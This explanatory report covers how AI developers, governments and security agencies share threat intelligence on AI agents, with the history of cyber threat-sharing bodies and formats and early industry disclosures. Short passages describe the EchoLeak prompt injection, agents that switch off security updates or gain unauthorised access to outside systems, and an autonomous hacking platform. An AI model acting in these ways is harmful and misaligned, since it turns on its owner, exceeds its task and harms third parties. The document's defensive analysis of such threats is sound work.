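# Sharing threat intelligence on AI agents between developers, governments and security agencies

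## What threat information on AI agents is and who holds it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code shell or other software. For example, an agent told to keep a server running will read the server's logs, pick a likely fault, type commands and check the result, often with nobody watching each step. Guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate issued in May 2026 with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts lists an agent's usual parts as a large language model that interprets the situation and chooses the next action, plus tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning routine. An attacker can interfere with any of these parts and may leave traces there.

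Developers (companies that train and serve advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) see some of the harm that involves agents, while victims, cloud hosts and government security agencies see other parts. Threat sharing means passing what one party has learned to another that can use it. Industries did this for ordinary cyber attacks long before agents existed, through member bodies called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), a standard record format (STIX) and colour labels that limit how far a recipient may share the information (the Traffic Light Protocol, or TLP).

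### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the older practice of sharing cyber threat information. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines threat information as anything that helps an organisation defend itself or notice an intruder. The simplest sort is the indicator, a specific trace of an attack, such as the internet address of a server that controls malicious software, a file's fingerprint or the subject line of a fraudulent email. A machine can check a log against a list of indicators in seconds, but an attacker can often change the indicators nearly as fast. A technique is a method of attack that stays recognisable when the indicators change, such as trying one common password on thousands of accounts.

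Threat intelligence is threat information that analysts have combined, interpreted and given enough context for someone to make a decision. An internet address alone is threat information. It becomes intelligence when an analyst adds that the address belongs to a group that has attacked hospitals since spring and gets in through one brand of file-transfer software, because a hospital then knows what to fix.

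A near miss is an event in which an agent or attacker tried something harmful but failed or was stopped before causing harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines the term more broadly, as any unplanned event that caused no loss but could have under other conditions. Official bodies disagree on whether such events count as "AI incidents", according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). International aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II banking framework uses them as data for managing risk. The OECD, the rich countries' policy organisation, reserves "incident" for events that led to harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to one a "hazard". There is a good case for investigating near misses as aviation does, since a failed attack can reveal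 the technique as well as a successful one, with much less harm. But firms on the internet block hostile log-ins constantly, and a channel that carried every one of them would be too crowded to be useful.

### Three kinds of agent threat

The simplest kind of agent threat is misuse by a person, as when a thief uses an agent to break into a company's payroll server. Ready-made tools for this exist. In November 2026 the FBI warned of ARTEX, an open-source platform in which a language model runs an intrusion from the first scan to the theft of data. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) relayed the FBI's finding that attackers had used it since at least August against manufacturers, banks, governments, hospitals and others.

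An attack on an agent turns it against its owner. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads its user's mail and documents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information to an outsider, with no action by the user. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. This method of planting instructions in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection.

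Agents can also take harmful actions that nobody asked for. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they cause restarts. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) mentions more serious cases from 2026, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

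Pustozerova and colleagues, who gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting security incidents with agents, point out that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious actor and a harmed system operator. EchoLeak fits that assumption well. Misuse fits it less well, because the attacker's tool is a third company's product and runs on that company's computers. When an agent breaks in unprompted, there may be no malicious actor. Yet the company whose server an agent enters may find the same log entries in all three cases. An investigator needs the instructions the agent received to tell whether it was working for a thief, had been hijacked or had overstepped its task, and the victim does not have those instructions.

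### Four views of one intrusion

A developer's servers process the requests to the models it hosts, so the developer can hold the fullest record of what an agent did. According to Ezell and colleagues, this record can include the prompts, the web pages and files that reached the model, its written reasoning, its tool calls, and the times and account identifiers that link them. Some of this information may be deleted or never stored. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. Even a complete record may not settle whether a request was criminal, because a hired security tester and a criminal hacker make much the same requests.

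The victim has evidence of the intrusion, such as source addresses, commands, new files and data leaving the network. It usually cannot tell whether a person or an agent typed the commands, though their pace may be a hint. The cloud host, which rents out the machines that attackers work from, knows who pays for the machines and which addresses they contact, but encryption hides most of the content. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, reported that executives at Amazon, a very large host, think attackers with these tools move quickly and blend in, even though the tools leave recognisable traces.

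Security agencies are particularly well placed to know an actor's past targets and habits. They collect reports from many victims, and some also intercept communications or run human sources. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes numerous incidents with ARTEX and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. No single victim could have known how widespread the incidents were. The number of federal agencies affected is not public, and a spokesperson would not give it to Greig for *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026).

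An invented case shows how the views fit together. A criminal group wants patient records. It opens two accounts with developer A, poses as a security consultancy, and has A's agent write a program that tests forty hospitals' file-transfer servers for a known flaw. The group runs the program from three machines at a cloud host. Over the first weekend, it tries twelve of the hospitals and gets into two. It then uses a model from developer B to sort the stolen files.

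| Party | What it has on record | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Two accounts, their prompts and connecting address, the program, the list of forty hospitals | Whether the hospitals agreed to a test; whether anyone got in |
| Developer B | One account sorting medical files | Where the files came from |
| First hospital entered | A session from an unfamiliar address; a large upload to an unknown web domain | Who did it, with what tool, and who else has the same problem |
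| Hospital that kept the group out | A few rejected requests | Whether these differ from the scans it gets every day |
| Cloud host | Three machines on one payment card; encrypted traffic to twelve hospitals and two developers | What the traffic contained; honest testers produce the same pattern |
| Security agency | A case file from last year with the group's habits and a domain it used | That the group is active again, and after hospitals |

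The address in the first hospital's log belongs to one of the rented machines, and developer A's two accounts connected from it. The domain that received the upload is in the agency's old file. The host's billing record links that machine to the other two, whose addresses appear at the second hospital and in developer B's records. Someone with all of this information would know the actor, the method and, from A's list, the 28 hospitals not yet attacked. Developer A had that list from the start, but without a report from a hospital it had no proof of a crime. A match on one address would be weak evidence, since hosts reassign addresses and unrelated customers can share one. The domain and the payment card make the evidence much stronger.

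Johnson and colleagues use invented cases to make a similar argument. In one, companies in the same industry pool years of notes and find that attacks they had logged separately probably came from the same actor. In another, a retailer shares nothing and fails to notice for weeks that millions of card numbers have been stolen. The card companies discover the theft because they can see that the defrauded customers had all shopped there. Attackers then use the same method successfully against other retailers. These cases are teaching examples, not evidence of how often sharing works.

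Agents probably increase the need to combine records. In a report on detecting agents that carry out cyber attacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) observe that attackers already split the steps of an operation among several models and systems. They expect that if this continues, no single point of observation will gather enough data for reliable detection.

### The intelligence cycle

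Intelligence services describe their work as a loop. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* lists six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. A shorter version is more practical for network defenders: collect, analyse, share, act and give feedback. Acting is a separate step because the recipient of a warning often has to act on it.

In the hospital case, collection means that the hospital saves its logs and developer A preserves the account records before they expire. An analyst compares the two, decides how much the matching address proves, and writes down the actor, the technique and a degree of confidence. The other hospitals then receive the addresses and the domain, for their machines to block, and a description of the flaw, for their staff to fix. Developer A closes the accounts and the host shuts down the machines. A week later,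 one hospital reports that a blocked address now belongs to an innocent customer, and another has found a new domain, so the analyst withdraws the address and adds the new domain. Johnson and colleagues stress this last step, and want sharing groups to record how long an indicator stays valid and to have a way of correcting or retracting it. The purpose of the loop is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase they credit to the security specialist Tony Sager.

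Acting on threat information can conflict with collecting more of it. Once developer A closes the accounts, the group knows that someone has noticed and may move to another model. If A leaves them open to learn more, the group may harm another hospital in the meantime. Some sharing groups even forbid members to look up a suspect domain during an investigation, because the lookup might alert its owner.

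### Where agents strain the cycle

Speed is the most obvious problem. CISA judges that the new tools have increased the pace of attacks, the number of targets and the variety of routes attackers try, but have not changed attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. Software can collect threat data and block attacks at machine speed, but analysts' judgement and lawyers' approval mostly take longer. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security firm Frenos, says that if the FBI sees the same thing at three companies, the fourth should hear in time to act. The ARTEX warning was public by 17 November, but the campaigns it covered went back at least to August. Investigators may have dated the first cases only in hindsight, and may have warned some victims privately, so this gap is a poor measure of the FBI's reaction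 time. Even so, it is very long compared with an attack that takes a weekend. A fast warning is also only useful if the recipient can act on it. Thomas gives the example of someone at a small water utility who gets the alert at two in the morning and must work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water.

An agent can also respond to the same prompt with different actions, because a language model's output is partly random and the agent's surroundings change. Older automated attacks ran one script on every machine, so one signature could stop them all. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect signatures of agents to be harder to establish and to go out of date sooner. The reports from late 2026 are somewhat more encouraging. If CISA is right that the techniques have not changed, a description of a technique should stay useful longer than a list of addresses, and the Amazon executives'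 remark about recognisable traces supports the same conclusion. But both describe the tools of one season, and tools that write new code for each target could reduce that advantage.

In ordinary security, a warning often tells users to install a new version, but some faults in AI agents have no patch. Microsoft could repair EchoLeak, but prompt injection as a class remains because agents take in instructions and outside data through the same stream of text. Pustozerova and colleagues describe incidents in which every component works as intended and the harm arises from how the components interact. A useful warning then has to describe the whole sequence: what the agent read, what it had in memory, which tools it called and with whose permissions. Some of that evidence may vanish when the run ends, and what survives can be full of confidential material. The usual advice is to remove permissions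 from the agent or require a person to approve its actions, both of which make the agent less useful to its owner.

The widest gap in the record concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer can see the prompts sent to a model on its own computers, but not those sent to a copy running on a user's. An open-source attack platform doesn't create this gap if it sends its requests to a developer's paid service, because that developer can still see them. If the hospital thieves had used downloaded models on their rented machines, neither the two developers nor the list of the 28 hospitals still to come would appear in the table. If the group had run the models on its own hardware, the host's records would be missing too, leaving only the hospitals' logs and last year's case file. Mittelsteadt and colleagues single out the prospect of a sophisticated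 attack beyond the reach of any model provider or cloud host as especially worrying.

It is also unclear who would report such an attack. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) leaves the question to later research but suggests that the duty might fall on whoever hosts the model. That would help little when the attacker hosts it. As a partial remedy, Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend honeypots, which are decoy systems built to attract attackers and record what they do. Honeypots work whichever model drives the agent, but they record only the agents that reach them.

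## Cyber threat sharing before AI, 1998 to 2022, and how well it worked

Most of the channels for sharing information about AI agents copy arrangements that companies and governments built for ordinary cyber attacks. In the United States these date from May 1998, when a presidential directive told officials to encourage the owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids, to set up private Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). According to *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003), members were meant to tell each other about break-ins and how to prevent them, and to receive the government's warnings. In a typical ISAC, a member that finds an intruder sends a report to the centre's analysts, who remove the member's name if it wants to stay anonymous, compare the report with others and send the result to all the other members.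 The AI-ISAC that US officials proposed in 2025 borrows this design.

### Formats, labels and catalogues

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) gives threat records the fixed layout that machines need to share them. The American research organisation MITRE developed it for the Department of Homeland Security, and the standards body OASIS took it over in 2015. A STIX record consists of small linked objects. In the invented hospital case, one object, an "indicator", would hold the domain that received the stolen files and the dates between which the indicator is valid. Other objects would describe the criminal group and its method of entry, and "relationship" objects would link the domain to the group and the group to the method. A hospital that finds the domain in its own log can add a "sighting", and the author of an indicator can revoke it if it no longer holds.

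TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) moves these records between machines. A server stores them in collections, and a member's software periodically checks for new records in the collections it has permission to read.

*Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2019 paper by Li, Dunn and colleagues, pointed out that STIX and similar standards had settled the format of threat data but not its vocabulary. Several suppliers labelled addresses "scanner", a term that could mean a machine looking for open ports or one probing for a known flaw. Others wrote only "malicious" or "suspicious", so the recipient could not tell whether to block the address or just watch it.

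MISP (originally the Malware Information Sharing Platform) is free software that grew out of work at the Belgian defence ministry in 2011. Each organisation runs its own copy. An analyst creates an "event" for an attack, adds the indicators and chooses whether to share it only within the organisation, with others on the same server, with connected servers or with everyone. The software also compares new indicators with old ones. If two hospitals on one server had each entered the upload domain, MISP would have shown their analysts the match.

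The Traffic Light Protocol deals with what people do after they receive the information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the labels, which it last revised in August 2022:

- **Red** is for the individual recipients only. Someone who hears it in a meeting may not repeat it, even to colleagues.
- **Amber** allows recipients to tell people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know. A stricter version, Amber+Strict, leaves out the clients.
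- **Green** allows recipients to tell peers and partner organisations in their wider community, but not to publish the information.
- **Clear**, called White before 2022, sets no limit on sharing.

The first hospital might mark its name red, the details of its faulty server amber and the thieves' domain green. The software does not enforce these colours. The protocol works because a member that leaks red information can expect to receive no more of it.

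ATT&CK, which MITRE opened to the public in 2015, is a catalogue of attack techniques. Each column covers one of the attacker's goals, such as getting in, obtaining passwords or stealing data, and lists numbered techniques for achieving it, with known examples and advice on detection and prevention. Trying one common password on thousands of accounts is "password spraying", number T1110.003. Two companies that log an attack under that number can see that they faced the same technique, even if the attacks had no address or file in common.

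### Why members hold back

All these arrangements assume that members want to contribute. Gordon and colleagues tested that assumption with a model of two firms, each protecting one set of data. Firm 1 spends x₁ on security and would lose L₁ in a breach. It shares with firm 2 a fraction θ₁, between 0 and 1, of what it learns from that spending. Its probability of a breach, P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂), falls as it spends more and as it receives more from firm 2, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm chooses x₁ to minimize its total expected cost, P₁L₁ + x₁.

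Without sharing, each firm spends until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. In an invented example, both firms reach that point at 10. If an outside body then forces each to share half of what it learns, and a dollar's worth of shared information replaces a dollar of the recipient's own spending, each firm needs to spend only 10 minus half of what the other spends. Both settle at about 6.67, since 6.67 plus half of 6.67 is 10, and get the same protection as before for a third less money.

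Shared information may not replace a firm's own security spending dollar for dollar, in which case the firm's protection can rise or fall. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. But both firms spend less than would be best for the pair, because neither considers how its spending benefits the other.

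If nobody enforces sharing, each firm has an incentive to withhold. Suppose firm 1 withholds everything while firm 2 still shares half. Firm 2 has to spend the full 10. Firm 1 receives information worth 5 for free and spends only 5 itself, less than the 6.67 it spent when both shared. Firm 2 has the same incentive. Once both withhold, each spends 10, although both would prefer enforced sharing. Sharing hurts the sharer here because a well-informed partner spends less and so has less information to give back.

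Gordon and colleagues propose a theoretical remedy in which the sharing body charges each firm for the other's actual losses, minus the losses expected if both behaved ideally. It would then be in each firm's own interest to minimise the pair's total cost. But to set the charge, the body would need to know each member's potential losses and how that member's spending affects its risk, which no ISAC is likely to know. The paper also mentions subsidies, state-backed insurance and regulation.

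The paper offers little real-world evidence. In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. Free-riding could explain this, but so could embarrassment or not knowing that an ISAC existed.

The model also omits two factors with opposite effects on sharing. It assumes that a firm gains nothing when a rival suffers a breach, so it understates the incentive to withhold information in a competitive industry. It also assumes that firms interact only once, whereas security staff in the same industry may deal with each other for years and can stop sharing with a colleague who gives nothing back. Gordon and colleagues knew that such personal ties led to sharing, but set them aside as "unpredictable and ephemeral". Later interviews suggest that these ties were among the more useful channels for sharing.

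### How little the feeds had in common

By the late 2010s a company could subscribe to dozens of threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators. Li and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file fingerprints every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. The sources included public blocklists, commercial services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, where hundreds of organisations pooled data. The researchers sorted the address feeds by type of threat and counted the entries that appeared in more than one feed of the same type.

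Most addresses appeared in only one feed. This was true of 73% of addresses listed for scanning the internet, 88% of those listed for guessing passwords, and over 97% of those listed for the other four types of threat. The fingerprint feeds also barely overlapped. A comparison with feeds from 2016 gave similar results, so the low overlap was not limited to one period.

Low overlap does not prove that feeds are bad, because each supplier may watch a different part of the internet, and a buyer of several feeds would then get more coverage. To check how much the feeds covered together, the team used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. Any machine that contacts many of these addresses in a few minutes is almost certainly scanning. Over three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses. All the scanning feeds combined listed under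 2% of them, and around 10% of the largest scanners.

The feeds were also late and sometimes wrong. Most scanning feeds ran a median of one to three days behind the telescope, and one ran nearly nine days behind. Of the 47 address feeds, 21 listed addresses of very popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox, so a company that blocked everything on its feeds could have cut its own staff off from those sites. Larger feeds were not reliably faster or more accurate than small ones. Scanning is crude and very common, though, so poor coverage of it does not necessarily mean equally poor coverage of a skilled group that attacks one industry.

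Expensive threat intelligence, for which leading vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, is supposed to cover such groups. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors' indicators from 2013 to 2018 for 22 attacking groups that both claimed to track. The researchers had access to the data because one of them worked as an intern at a customer. On average, the two vendors had 2.8% of IP addresses, 4.0% of domains and 2.5% of file fingerprints in common.

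Some of the gap may come from naming, because vendors invent their own names for groups. The team used a public list to match the names, and any mismatch would lower the overlap. But the gap is so large that naming probably doesn't explain all of it. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, the slower vendor listed it more than a month later on average. That figure is rough because it is based on only 44 indicators. If it is close, a customer of one vendor could be unaware for weeks of a server that the other vendor's customers were already blocking.

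The same team interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. All 14 valued context, meaning information that helped them understand an alert and explain it to others, while only three brought up price. They liked small, carefully chosen feeds because they worried much more about their analysts' limited time than about the attacks such feeds might miss. One analyst's team had started to filter out constant emails from a trusted group, but would probably read a source that wrote twice a year. The head of a security team at an internet provider said one paid source had "negative value" because checking its false alarms took so long.

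One bank, facing an advanced attacker, asked four vendors separately what they knew and compared their answers with its own observations. One vendor had nothing and another was plainly wrong. The bank repeated the exercise a few times and kept the two that had been right. Most interviewees had no such method and relied on their analysts' impressions. Bouwman and colleagues warn that even vendors may not know how much of an attacker's activity they see, since nobody has a complete record to compare with.

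### An open coalition in the pandemic

One explanation for thin coverage is that companies share only within closed groups, which often expect members to contribute as much as they take. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, by contrast, let anyone join its online workspace or use its blocklist for free. Joshua Saxe of the security firm Sophos founded it in March 2020 to collect information on threats that exploited the pandemic, and within three months it had over 4,000 members. For *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined openly as researchers and tracked what members submitted, what reached the blocklist and whether other defences had acted sooner.

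Of the 738 people who joined the coalition's group for submitting machine-readable indicators, 47 submitted any, and ten of those supplied 90% of the total. The rest may have been free-riding, but many may have had nothing to submit. The two-firm model cannot explain why the ten largest contributors gave their work away. Companies such as Microsoft and Symantec also contributed, and commercial sources supplied most of the final list.

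The checking process did more harm than the lack of contributors. The coalition ran each submitted domain through VirusTotal, a service that checks it with dozens of security scanners. The coalition listed a domain if ten or more scanners flagged it as malicious and dropped it if fewer than four did. Volunteers were supposed to review the rest by hand, but probably could not keep up. The rule kept false alarms rare, but a domain could get in only after many scanners had already recognised it, so just 5.14% of the domains that members submitted reached the list. The organisers lowered the threshold for some trusted companies. A tool that let all members help review domains became available in June, after most of them had stopped taking part.

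As a result, the list drifted away from the pandemic. Of its 46,832 domains, 2.6% contained a word connected with the pandemic, fewer than contained "whatsapp". A registrar, registry or browser-protection service had acted before the coalition on 58.4% of all listed domains, but on only 25.1% of the pandemic domains. The coalition therefore acted first or alone on about 900 pandemic domains, a modest but real gain for a body of 4,000 people. This gain came from the new type of threat, which the checking rule was most likely to reject because existing scanners did not yet recognise it.

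### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects firms that share threat data, required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a way to receive it. In 2016 the department opened Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free and voluntary service later run by its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Participants exchanged machine-readable indicators and "defensive measures", such as rules for detecting an attack. CISA distributed them through three collections: one for federal agencies, one for all participants and one for organisations that had signed a closer cooperation agreement. CISA did not give a company's name to other agencies without the company's consent.

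The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has audited the service repeatedly. DHS OIG (2020) credited CISA with more participants and more indicators since 2016, but found little improvement in the quality of the information. It blamed the small number of participants who contributed anything, late technical standards and too few staff. DHS OIG (2022) reached a similar verdict on 2019 and 2020. The information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", in a passage that Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes. Those were the service's busiest years by number of participants. What followed appears in DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), which gives the yearly figures:

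| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators shared through CISA's service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mostly because one federal partner that had supplied about nine million of them stopped sharing. It stopped because of unspecified security concerns, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The recovery in 2024 also depended on one contributor, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without it, the year's total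 would have been at most about 2.3 million.

The loss of participants is harder to explain. The Record reported in 2024 that auditors blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. That could explain a slow decline, but hardly the loss of half the participants in a single year. Many may have left because they found the data of little use, which would fit the earlier complaints about quality. The evidence on this is poor. For the 2025 audit, DHS OIG asked 135 participants for their views and heard from ten, all private organisations. Those ten called the service useful, but participants who had given up on it were unlikely to answer.

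CISA put the average running cost of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) at $1 million a month. With 105 participants in 2024, that comes to about $114,000 each per year, near the bottom of the price range for a leading commercial vendor. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AIS, since an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) counts as one participant but can pass the data on to all its members. Counting indicators was a bad way to judge the service, because ten million unexplained addresses may help a hospital less than one paragraph about how the attackers got in.

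Secrecy also slowed sharing by the government. A water company, for example, could not use a warning held in a classified system if its staff had no security clearance. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that inspectors general had reported the same barriers to sharing for years, and that CISA and others planned to make it easier to release unclassified details from classified systems.

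### The conditions that made sharing useful

Small groups of people who knew each other seem to have done better than open lists. The head of an oil and gas company's threat team told Bouwman's interviewers that colleagues in the same industry often warned the company earlier than its paid suppliers did. Trust lets members of a small group send unfinished findings to people they believe will respect a red or amber label, and members can notice who never contributes. An open service with hundreds of subscribers can't assure them that labels will be respected or that non-contributors will be noticed.

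The case for small groups is weaker than it sounds, however, because it rests mainly on the word of satisfied members. Researchers measured public feeds because they could get them, and nobody has measured trusted groups in the same way. Warnings from these groups can also be rough. An analyst at a bank said that a contact elsewhere might send a few indicators or a short note, whereas a vendor's report included the explanation. Closed groups also don't help the small hospitals and water utilities outside them, which probably need the warnings most. The best arrangement is probably for a small group to work out what is happening before a wider warning goes out with the sensitive details removed.

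How much context and speed matter depends on how the recipient will use the data. Automated blocking requires addresses within hours and with very few mistakes, because each mistake cuts off legitimate traffic. An investigator working on last month's break-in can tolerate old data and false matches, but needs to know where an indicator came from and what it means. AIS sent all recipients much the same kind of record. The pandemic coalition put accuracy first, although its list was meant to catch new threats early, before anyone could be sure of them.

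### Which results may not carry over to agents

When two feeds are both meant to list the internet's scanners, low overlap is a sign that both miss a lot. Low overlap would mean something different among AI developers, because each keeps records of its own customers. Two developers' records could have almost nothing in common even if each developer detected every criminal among its customers. A fairer test is how often a tip from one developer leads the other to an attacker it had missed.

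The free-rider result could reverse. Gordon and colleagues assume that information from a partner replaces a firm's own effort. In the hospital case, it makes that effort more productive, because developer A's list and the hospital's log are more useful together. A partner who learns more then has reason to look harder, and it shares some of what it finds. This changes the sign of the final step in the model's algebra, so sharing lowers the sharer's own costs as long as the partner shares something in return. Gordon and colleagues mention such an effect in a footnote and call it unrealistic. That judgment was reasonable for two similar firms with similar firewalls, but it is much less so for a developer and a victim who see different parts of the same attack. The case of two rival developers is somewhere in between.

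The shortage of analysts' time may ease as well. Customers in 2019 preferred small feeds because people had to read the alerts. AI agents can now sort through far more alerts, which might make large, untidy collections useful again. But agents cannot supply missing context or make a month-old indicator current.

The older sharing arrangements help least when an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to, because their members normally report as victims. A developer reporting its own agent's break-in is closer to the party at fault, and may be giving evidence to a regulator or to someone who will sue. The free-rider model leaves out that legal risk. The address in the victim's log may also belong to a respectable company whose other traffic nobody would want to block.

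## First disclosures and the first government procedure, 2023 to early 2025

AI developers made their first joint promise to share threat information in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In the second commitment, reprinted in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities, risks to trust and safety, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

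To comply, each company only had to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards and best practices. Such a forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new threats, according to the text, but a company could join one and never report anything. The commitment had no deadline, no list of events to report and no named government office to receive the reports.

Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, suggested that the White House's endorsement might also ease fears that antitrust law would limit cooperation between rivals.

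### Five state-linked groups, February 2024

The first prominent exchange was between Microsoft and OpenAI, which were already close partners. On 14 February 2024 they named five state-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's services. According to *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (Microsoft, 2024), Microsoft's analysts were tracking more than 300 attacking groups, including 160 state actors, and watched the infrastructure that these groups were known to use. They passed what they saw to OpenAI, which could see what the attackers had typed. OpenAI then looked for misuse of its platform and closed the accounts it identified.

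| Group (Microsoft's name) | Link | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging; simple scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding think tanks and experts on North Korea; text for fraudulent emails; reading up on known software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, probably the Revolutionary Guard | Fraudulent emails, one of them meant to lure prominent feminists to a fake website; code; ways to switch off antivirus software |
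| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies; fixing code |

Salmon Typhoon also asked for help with code that might have been malicious, and the model refused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that the company's models added little to what attackers could already do with ordinary tools. Microsoft had found no significant attacks using the models it monitored closely, and no particularly new techniques.

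That conclusion was probably right for those groups. But the method started from groups and infrastructure that Microsoft already knew, so it was likely to miss a new group, or a known one using unfamiliar machines.

Other defenders could not do much with the published details, because neither company gave internet addresses, account names or the number of accounts closed. Microsoft instead described nine techniques and proposed adding them to ATT&CK and to ATLAS, MITRE's companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems. "LLM-informed reconnaissance", for example, means using a language model to research a target. The vocabulary was still rough, since Microsoft's profiles of the groups used two labels that were not on its list. In all nine techniques, a person gets help from a model rather than having it carry out the attack itself.

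Microsoft also promised that whenever it detected a known attacker using another company's AI service, it would promptly notify that company and share the relevant data, so that the company could check the finding and decide what to do. This was much more specific than the White House commitment. The February case was an easy test of the promise, because Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and cloud host. Rivals also had reason to cooperate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described actors, apparently from China, who seemed to have used or tried to use models from both OpenAI and another American developer.

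### How the companies scored on sharing

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed all 16 signatories against 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

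Four of the indicators concerned information sharing:

- **Belonging to a forum:** all 16 companies passed, because all had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group that a government body had set up.
- **Belonging to a forum that shares information on risks:** seven passed (43.8%), mostly as members of the Frontier Model Forum.
- **Sharing with other companies:** nine passed (56.3%).
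- **Sharing with government:** two passed (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic.

The average over these four is 53%, about the same as the companies' average for all 30 indicators. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their score for sharing with government through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models for risks. A company could sign such an agreement without ever telling a security agency about an attacker, so the score measures something rather different from sharing threat intelligence. Microsoft failed the indicator, although it hosted a government exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024.

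The study probably also missed some sharing, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, and a confidential tip about an attacker normally leaves no public trace. The two companies that passed could show some non-public sharing with government, and others may have shared without being able to show it. The result is still a fair criticism of the commitments, because outsiders could not tell whether the signatories had kept their promise. The researchers recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment, and suggest that companies report on their actions after, say, six months.

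### New channels and two exercises

Meanwhile, government bodies were setting up places to send such information. In September 2023, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, announced an AI Security Center to find weaknesses in AI systems, work with industry and issue security advice. The centre has apparently been renamed. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, an October 2026 guide by NIST, NSA and CISA, lists the NSA's "Super Intelligence Security Center" as a co-author.

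MITRE opened its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024. An organisation could report an attack on an AI system, or a failure of one, and MITRE would share an anonymised version with the other members. MITRE already helped run a similar scheme for airlines' safety data. Removing names makes it easier for a company to admit a failure, but harder for other members to ask follow-up questions or match the case to their own logs. The scheme was therefore better suited to sharing lessons about techniques than to pursuing a particular attacker.

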